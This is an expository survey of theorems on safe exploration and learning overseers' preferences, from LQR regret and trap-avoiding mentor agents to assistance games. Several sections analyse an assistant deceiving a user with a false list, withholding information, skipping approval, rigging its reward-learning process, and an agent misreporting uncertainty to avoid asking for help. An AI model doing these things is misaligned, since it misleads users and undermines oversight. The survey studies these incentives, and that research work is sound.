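Over much longer runs, the case for sophisticated probing is weaker. Researchers measure performance in such runs by regret, which is a controller's total cost minus that of the best controller designed with exact knowledge of the system. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) shows that, for linear systems with costs quadratic in the state and input, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is proportional to the square of the model's error once the model is accurate enough. Halving the error therefore cuts the extra cost to a quarter.

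This makes a little noise go a long way. Suppose that a certainty-equivalent controller adds noise with variance v to its input for T steps. The noise costs about Tv in total. It also reduces the squared error of the model to about 1/(Tv), so acting on a slightly wrong model for T steps costs about 1/v. Leaving out constants,

regret ≈ 1/v + Tv.

This is lowest when v = 1/√T, which gives a regret of 2√T. That is 200 over 10,000 steps (0.02 a step) and 2,000 over a million steps (0.002 a step). In Mania and colleagues' version, the controller does not need to know T in advance, because the variance of the noise falls over time in proportion to 1/√t.

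Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T across these problems, however carefully it plans its probes. This ruled out other researchers' conjecture that a better algorithm might reduce regret to the order of log T, which grows far more slowly. Better planning can still lower regret by a constant factor, which may matter a great deal over 100 steps.

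The result does not apply to a single trial in which a mistake may be permanent. It holds only once the model is accurate enough for the certainty-equivalent controller to stabilise the system. Mania and colleagues stress that this controller needs a much more accurate model than a robust controller does. The theorem gives no guarantee during the experiments that produce such a model, when the controller has the least information about the system.

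Their problem also averages the loss over an unlimited run. Suppose an early jolt breaks the motor's coupling and causes a single loss of 20. This adds 0.002 per step over 10,000 steps, and nothing over an unlimited run. If the broken coupling leaves the motor useless, the theorem does not apply, because it assumes a linear system with a stabilising controller. The effect of every jolt dies away in such a system, so the model contains no traps.

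The regret also leaves out side effects. The noise weakens but never stops, and its variance adds up to about 200 over the first 10,000 steps. If each push harms a third party in proportion to the square of its size, the total harm keeps growing even as the harm per step approaches zero.

### Dual-gatekeeper: a safety check and an exploration budget

A designer can also limit exploration directly. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Dual-gatekeeper, a method that allows an experiment only if it passes a safety check and fits within a budget.

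Each time the controller replans, it generates several informative manoeuvres of different lengths. It pairs each one with a backup policy that continues the mission without deliberate exploration, and rejects the pair unless both are safe. It counts any predicted cost of the manoeuvre beyond that of the backup against the exploration budget. Among the manoeuvres that fit within the budget, it chooses the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most, with a preference for shorter ones. If none qualifies, it uses a safe backup or continues with its earlier policy. After each segment, it rules out values of the unknown quantities that do not fit the measurements.

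Naveed and colleagues tested a version with a strict safety guarantee on a simulated quadrotor drone whose air resistance was unknown. A manoeuvre passed only if it was safe for every air resistance still possible and every disturbance within a known limit, and if it ended where the backup policy could safely take over. A second version drove a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip. It simulated each policy 1,000 times and accepted the policy only if a statistical upper limit on its probability of failure was within a chosen tolerance.

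The table compares Dual-gatekeeper with passive learning and with a controller that always included a weighted information term in its objective. It gives each cost as a percentage of the cost without learning. The racing results use a tolerance of 5% and the best information weight that Naveed and colleagues tried.

| Task | Passive learning | Weighted information | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
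| Quadrotor, course 1 | 70.85 | 91.26 | 64.13 |
| Quadrotor, course 2 | 78.20 | 81.52 | 77.72 |
| Quadrotor, course 3 | 78.24 | 80.84 | 77.19 |
| Racing car | 14.85 | 15.26 | 14.53 |

The weighted information term reduced uncertainty the most in all four tasks but led to higher costs than passive learning. In the race, Dual-gatekeeper spent 10.5 seconds on informative driving, compared with 71 to 76 seconds for the controllers with a positive information weight. Dual-gatekeeper's advantage over passive learning was small in three of the four tasks, which suggests that ordinary driving and flying already provided most of the useful information.

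The safety guarantee requires the designer to know in advance the right form of model, limits certain to contain the unknown quantities, and a limit on outside disturbances. The unknown quantities must stay constant, and the controller must measure the system's full state exactly. The controller also needs a definition of which states are safe and a workable backup from the start. If it finds no safe backup at the first step, it reports failure and stops. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may lack several of these.

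Even when these conditions hold, the racing version allows some risk. In a test on a slippery track with a tolerance of 1%, the car broke no limit during eight seconds of driving. With tolerances of 5% and 10%, the method allowed more ambitious manoeuvres, and the car exceeded the limit on tyre forces both times. One run at each setting is too few to establish a failure rate. The tolerance applies to each replanning decision, so the risk over a whole lap can be higher. If a lap had 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64%.

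The budget limits only the predicted cost of exploration, so the actual cost may be higher. Within the budget, the method still maximizes the reduction in uncertainty without calculating whether the mission needs it. Naveed and colleagues leave the link between less uncertainty and lower future costs to later work.

The budget counts only costs to the mission, so a manoeuvre that adds no mission cost can pass the budget check however much it disturbs someone nearby. On the first quadrotor course, the method used none of its budget of 16.88, because the predicted cost of its informative manoeuvres never exceeded that of the backups.

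## Theorems on exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

The √T results for linear systems depend on the effect of every jolt dying away. Many real environments contain traps, so one early experiment can ruin everything that follows. Theorists have asked what a learning agent can still guarantee in such environments. Most of their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximize the total.

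### Traps and the ergodicity assumption

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of the problem. An agent can take action a or action b. In one environment, a gives a reward of 1 every time, while b sends the agent to a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. In another environment, the effects are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it acts, and a wrong first action cannot be undone, so no learning method can do well in both. If the agent picks its first action at random, it loses on average half of the reward it could have had, however long it runs.

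Most theorems about reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that someone regularly resets the agent to its starting state. Under either assumption, the agent can try everything, because no mistake is permanent. Kosoy points out that an agent using a method designed to achieve low regret under such assumptions will eventually enter every trap it encounters.

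Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming ergodicity is more dangerous than most simplifications. A method designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on other noise, whereas one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in an environment with traps, because its design ignores that possibility.

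### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Cohen and colleagues allow any computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. What happens next may depend on everything the agent has done so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from that history. Its value, V, is the agent's expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that the maximum is 1. V* is the value of the best policy from the same point.

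A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V* − V → 0 as time passes.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all steps so far tends to zero. Suppose one button gives reward 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives reward 1 with probability 1/3. Under the strong condition, the agent's probability of pressing the better button must approach 1. Under the weak condition, the agent may still press the worse button with certainty on some steps, as long as the share of such steps approaches zero.

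Both definitions start from the agent's current situation. An agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward is optimal from then on, since nothing better is available. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a weaker standard than low regret, which includes losses from the beginning.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

The main theorem also assumes "No Heaven" in the real environment, meaning that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. Getting that close would require near-maximal rewards almost all the time, so the assumption still allows occasional maximal rewards.

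Under this assumption, for any event and any strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. An agent has access as long as it keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would bring about the event with at least some fixed probability. The event may be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost access to its own destruction "incapacitated", because a person or an autopilot that had lost such access would have lost much of its normal ability to act.

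The proof rests on a "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will carry out every computable course of action in that situation infinitely often. Suppose instead that it carried out some course of action only three times:

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent's guarantee must cover it.
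2. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second environment, a fourth attempt would have been worth 1 every time the situation came up. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin.
4. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

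The same argument works for any finite number of attempts. For courses of action with several steps, the proof adds one step at a time.

The theorem follows because, if each attempt brings about the event with probability at least ε, the probability that n separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. Over infinitely many attempts, it is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which lose access once the opportunities no longer take up a lasting share of their time.

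Adding the neighbour's loss to the objective was enough to stop a harmful test in the motor example, but it would not stop an asymptotically optimal agent. If the chance to overload the motor kept recurring, such an agent would overload it again and again, perhaps ever more rarely, even if its reward fully counted the damage. It can never rule out that the next overload will lead to much higher reward.

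### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs need not try every action. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

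Always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 0 and goes back to action 0 if it gets nothing. With probability 1/4, it has found an action that pays 1 forever. Otherwise it has lost one payment, and its value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The trial is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. Suppose that much later, at step 100, it tries action 1 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and leaves a probability of only 1/103 that action 1 will ever pay. Another trial is then worth at most

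1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45 = 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries action 1 again, even if the action starts paying at step 101. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 or later would be enough to end its exploration for good.

The result resembles turn-off, which usually happens because an agent ignores the future value of information. This agent accounts for that value but concludes that the trial is not worth running.

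The first trial gains the agent 0.0875. As in the motor example, if the trial also caused more than 0.0875 of harm that the reward leaves out, it would be a net loss, and the agent would still run it.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem has no time limit. An agent that made one attempt a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it, would survive for about 2.7 million years on average.

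The proof also needs a very wide class of environments, including worlds in which an arbitrary act, after any number of fruitless repetitions, suddenly brings maximal reward forever. If a designer can rule out such worlds in advance, the proof no longer works. People routinely leave such possibilities untested. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tried it.

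Designers may not want the guarantee either. The Bayesian agent in the example lacks it, because it would miss an action that only began to give reward late. Some methods have it, including Thompson sampling. In that method, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

An event that was never within the agent's reach also counts as inaccessible, so a securely contained agent can satisfy the theorem without hurting anyone outside. The theorem is a good reason not to demand asymptotic optimality where traps exist, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary learning agents do harm.

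### Mentee: a mentor who explores

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It starts with probabilities over possible environments and mentor policies. It is more likely to defer the more it expects to change these probabilities by watching the mentor for a while.

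Mentee may seek information it does not need, as a controller with an exploration bonus may, but this mainly takes up the mentor's time because the mentor chooses the exploratory actions.

In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero because its finite initial uncertainty leaves it only a finite amount to learn. The mentor need not be skilled, but must avoid whatever the designers fear, and Mentee's initial beliefs must include the mentor's actual policy as a possibility. Deferring to the mentor makes only exploration safer. When Mentee acts on its own, it may still generalise badly and make a mistake it cannot undo.

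Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave an agent that entered it a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

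### Delegative reinforcement learning

Mentee's guarantee covers only its eventual performance. Kosoy bounds the agent's regret from the beginning, so the regret includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. The agent can act or delegate the action to an advisor. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", meaning that in every state it avoids actions that destroy long-run value and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

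The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, which can occasionally remove the true one, so a small risk of a trap remains.

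Kosoy proves that regret grows more slowly than the agent's planning horizon. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold, so the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The number of delegations grows roughly tenfold.

The agent can approach the best possible performance even if its advisor chooses at random among safe actions. But the advisor must never enter a trap, even by mistake. The result also requires a finite number of states and actions, and the agent's hypotheses must include the true one.

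### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) return to very general environments and try to make the agent safe when it acts alone. Their agent keeps only its most probable models of the world, taking just enough for their probabilities to sum to at least a chosen threshold β. It picks the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

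Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. It defers to the mentor when, according to a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, the mentor could do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. The agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has never happened before. The proof replaces the imaginary heaven behind each untried act, used in the "try everything" proof, with an imaginary hell. For any event E, the agent's models include a twin of the true environment in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens. Until then, the twin fits the evidence exactly as well as the true environment does, so experience cannot make it relatively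 less credible. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true environment and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this limit at 1% takes β = 0.99999.

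This theorem can cover side effects that nobody thought to put in the objective. Designers do not have to be able to describe the event or recognise it when it happens, as long as a program could detect it from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory. The mentor must not cause the event, but does not have to know which actions would lead to it. The protection against an event ends once it has happened, for example if the mentor has already overloaded the motor once. The agent is also just as wary of harmless new events as of dangerous ones.

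A pessimistic agent does not have to copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The main obstacle is that nobody can calculate such an agent's beliefs exactly except for very simple sets of models.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

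*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids the heavy calculation by using a measure of distance. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by seeing what the mentor does when it asks for help.

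Without some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be, asking only occasionally may be almost useless. Suppose a run has a million steps, and each situation is a random point between 0 and 1. Divide this range into 10,000 equal sections, and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action's chance of causing a catastrophe rises steadily from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, although the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose share of steps spent asking shrinks as the run gets longer also becomes almost certain to cause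 a catastrophe.

This result no longer holds under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that standard methods can learn. The environment must also allow "local generalization", meaning that the added risk from copying what the mentor did in a similar situation, instead of doing what the mentor would do now, is at most proportional to the distance between the situations. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor before taking any action that the mentor has not demonstrated in a sufficiently similar situation. As runs get longer, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both tend to zero.

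*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. It compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor each collect on their own paths from the same starting state. An agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids therefore falls further behind the mentor at every step.

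Both the regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, but sometimes only just. If n numbers describe a state, the bounds grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing a state | Requests as a share of a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
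| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent described by Plaut and colleagues never uses rewards, even if it could observe them. Its behaviour therefore satisfies the regret bound for every reward function at once, including an unwritten one that subtracts harm to a neighbour. The agent's average harm per step ends up at most slightly above the mentor's, but the agent may be careless about the neighbour if the mentor is.

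The mentor must follow a fixed policy and answer every request before the agent acts. The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee weakens accordingly. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

The agent must also measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an agent trained on video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut also concedes that an agent with bad aims would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help.

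### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has nobody to ask for help. It can always abstain, which is safe and earns a reward of zero, or it can commit to a policy it learned earlier, which works in familiar situations but may do unlimited damage in unfamiliar ones. When the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have done, so an agent that always abstains never learns.

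Some exploration is therefore necessary, but it has to depend on the situation. If extremely strange situations are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected loss. If every situation is very strange, no method can guarantee that the average loss tends to zero.

Liaw and Plaut assume that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. Their agent always abstains beyond a certain distance from the most familiar situation. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and keeps committing in each cell until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. The region's radius grows with the logarithm of the number of planned steps, from 13.8 for a million steps to 20.7 for a billion. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step tends to zero.

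This guarantee allows damage that is bad but affordable over the whole run, and it covers only damage that the reward counts.

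## Theorems on agents that learn what their overseers want

An agent can copy a safe mentor without learning what the mentor is trying to achieve. Other theorists study agents that don't know their objective and must learn it from the person they work for. Such an agent's information-gathering actions affect that person by changing what she sees or which questions she has to answer.

### Assistance games

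An assistance game is a model in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and the human's preferences, θ. The assistant starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human. It can help her more if it knows θ, so it has a reason to learn about her.

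Designers do not have to program this learning separately. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which neural networks trained on an assistance game invented ways to seek information and answer questions. Most early tests used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

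Watching someone may not be enough to find out what they want. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that an observer who sees only a user's actions may be unable to tell a biased user in one world from an unbiased user in another. For example, someone who always buys the same brand may like it best, or may permanently and wrongly believe that it lasts longer. If both kinds of user always act alike, watching for longer does not help. An assistant that only watches is in the same position as Péron and colleagues' controller at zero input.

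What an action reveals also depends on what the user would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, because the assistant's beliefs depend on the user's whole policy as well as on the action it sees. If the user would choose the same option under every possible θ, her choice carries no information about θ, and the assistant may then have reason to offer her different options.

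### Misleading a user to learn her preference

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares a user's goals would ever interfere with her observations. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if adding noise to the first could produce the second but not the reverse.

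In one example, a user picks one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. Some computers specialise in graphics processors (GPUs) and others in ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. Her choice now is worth at most 1. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer for her, and the right choice is worth 10.

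Suppose both computers on offer are CPU computers, one with AMD processors and one with Intel. If the assistant leaves the list alone, she picks her favourite make and gets 1, but the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. The assistant can instead alter the list so that one of them appears to be a GPU computer. Her choice then reveals the preference that matters later. But she gets a CPU computer either way, and only by luck one of her favourite make. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the expected rewards are:

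| What happens | First choice | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True list, user picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False list, user picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True list, user's pick follows a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True list, user also states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the user and the assistant have agreed that picking the first computer means "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider this code implausible because the user would have to ignore which computer she wants. They say a user acts naively if she takes the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world.

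Their Proposition 5.2 states that in some games, under every optimal pair of policies, either the user does not act naively or the assistant interferes with her observations. This holds even if the assistant has no private information, or can send her any message. The assistant could ask her about GPUs, but she could reply only through her choice of computer.

The incentive disappears if the assistant and the user can tell each other everything they know without penalty. By Theorem 5.3, every assistance game then has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere and the user acts naively, taking what she sees at face value.

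Emmons and colleagues warn that real communication takes the user time and effort, and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even where an assistant can send text messages. They are most concerned about assistants that make many decisions, since asking about each one would be a burden.

In the example, a small drawback to replying is enough to bring the incentive back, because stating the preference is worth only 0.5 more than the false list. The false list is better if the user's effort in replying subtracts more than 0.5, or if her reply has more than a 10% chance of getting lost and leaving the assistant to guess.

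The false list may also do harm that these rewards omit. The user's job may fail because it needed a GPU, or she may stop trusting the assistant. The false list gains 4.5 over a true list without communication, so any uncounted harm above 4.5 makes it worse than the true list. In a true assistance game, the shared reward function includes everything the user cares about, so harm to other people counts only if she cares about it. But engineers have to give a real assistant a set of possible reward functions, which may leave out the value the user places on accurate information.

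### The value of information with two parties

An optimal assistant can sometimes withhold information from a person whose goals it shares, even though free information never lowers a single agent's expected utility. Emmons and colleagues explain this with a second incentive to interfere, which arises when the assistant has knowledge that it can pass on only by interfering.

In one example, a user looks at a list of available versions of a program and installs one. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. The shorter list is less informative to someone who doesn't know why versions are missing, but a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer that every remaining version will work.

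Emmons and colleagues therefore judge interference by the assistant's whole policy as well as by single actions. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the user could add noise to what she sees and act as before, so the extra information could not make the pair worse off. This extends the single-agent result to two cooperating parties. In the cluster example, though, the optimal policy without interference requires the user to follow the code.

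Human error creates a third incentive. Suppose a short summary identifies the better of two options, and a full manual also gives the difference in value. In a model where people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, the user gets an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should give her the summary.

More information can also make an assistant ask for permission less often. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an assistant that can act at once, wait for the user's approval or switch itself off. In one example, it has some code for deleting the user's files. She may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code may be type A or type B, with every combination equally likely. Only the assistant sees the code type. Running the code has these rewards, and not running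 it is worth 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user knows only the first digit of her version, the assistant should always wait for her approval. She refuses if the digit is 1 and approves if it is 2, for an average reward of 1. If she knows the full version number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and wait only on type B. She can then infer from a request for approval that the code is type B, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the others. The average reward rises to 4/3, but on version 1.1 the assistant now runs type A code without approval, which loses 2.

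Garber and colleagues prove that better information or more communication never lowers the best average reward in these games, although either can make the assistant defer less. But if the user ignores what a request for approval reveals, giving her better information can lower the average reward, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

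The user's preferences in these games are fixed from the start, and her answers are only evidence about them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn their reward function from feedback while trying to maximise it. If the feedback determines the reward function, the agent has a reason to seek feedback that makes high rewards easy to get.

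Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 after the answer "banker" and 1 after the answer "doctor". How far the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents are likely to say:

| What the parents will say | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of learning |
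|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", at even odds | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment that determine the right reward function. Armstrong and colleagues write this as

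P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions affect which evidence it collects about μ, but they have no effect on P(R | μ), the link between the environment and the right reward function. When the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them tells the child which environment it is in.

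Learning is unriggable if no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child expects an even chance of "banker" from either parent, so the learning is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", their answers could both be facts about the environment only if banking and medicine were each the right career there. That is impossible, so the child's choice of which parent to ask partly determines the result.

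In the last row, the child knows both answers in advance and chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields at most 1. Judged by either career alone, asking the mother loses 1 and gains nothing. They prove that an optimal agent never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind when its learning is unriggable. When learning is riggable, the rewards can always be reassigned so that the optimal agent accepts one.

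An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. The chance of getting each reward function is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing at chess on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

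### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise a reward function written in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function, but if the function will be written an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise whatever would have been written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no evidence about what the message would otherwise have been.

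The general method fixes a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy in its actual environment. The agent may behave differently, but this no longer changes what counts as success.

They tested the idea in a small grid world with a square of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The agent asked a parent by walking to that parent's square, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual learner treated whatever she would say as correct. The scores in the table use the mother's answer for both learners.

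| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner | Reward | Counterfactual learner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
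| The same answer from both, at even odds | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

The ordinary learner wasted steps in the first case getting an answer it already knew, because only hearing the answer could change its reward function. In the second case, its reward function was an even mixture of those for the two careers until it asked, so the money was worth 5 to it. It avoided asking because any answer would have reduced that value to zero. This does not conflict with Good's theorem, which assumes that an observation does not change the agent's utilities.

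Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle many details in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A counterfactual agent must also estimate what someone would have said in a situation that never happened. It has no reason to rig the answer, but it still has a reason to find it out, and it may harm someone in the process.

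### Questions that change the answer

The wording of a question can affect a person's answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which three groups were asked about their preferences between behaviours, and only the wording of the question differed. One wording favoured a model in which people compare the total reward of each behaviour, and another favoured a model in which they compare how far each falls short of the best possible. The third was neutral. When the researchers used the favoured model to learn a reward function from a group's answers, the result led to near-optimal behaviour more often than when they used the same model on answers to the neutral question.

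The researchers could tell that the wording improved learning in this experiment because they knew which reward function the answers should lead to. An assistant that does not know the user's preferences cannot make this check. If a question makes the user's answers more consistent, the assistant may have understood her better or may have pushed her towards answers that fit its model.

Repeated interaction may change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when it can change a person's reward function. Each definition either may allow undesirable influence or makes the system impractically cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under a baseline policy.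 Like Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, this requires estimating something nobody can observe, and the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

### Causal influence diagrams

Designers can sometimes tell from a causal influence diagram whether an agent could have a reason to observe or control something. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, at least one node for its utility, and nodes for other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves several tests for these reasons that use only the arrows.

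The test for observation applies to variables that the decision does not affect. The first step is to add an arrow from the variable to the decision. The agent can have a reason to observe the variable only if it provides information about the utility that the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations already provide. For example, if school affects university applicants' grades and gender does not, a system that predicts those grades may benefit from knowing an applicant's school but gains nothing from knowing their gender.

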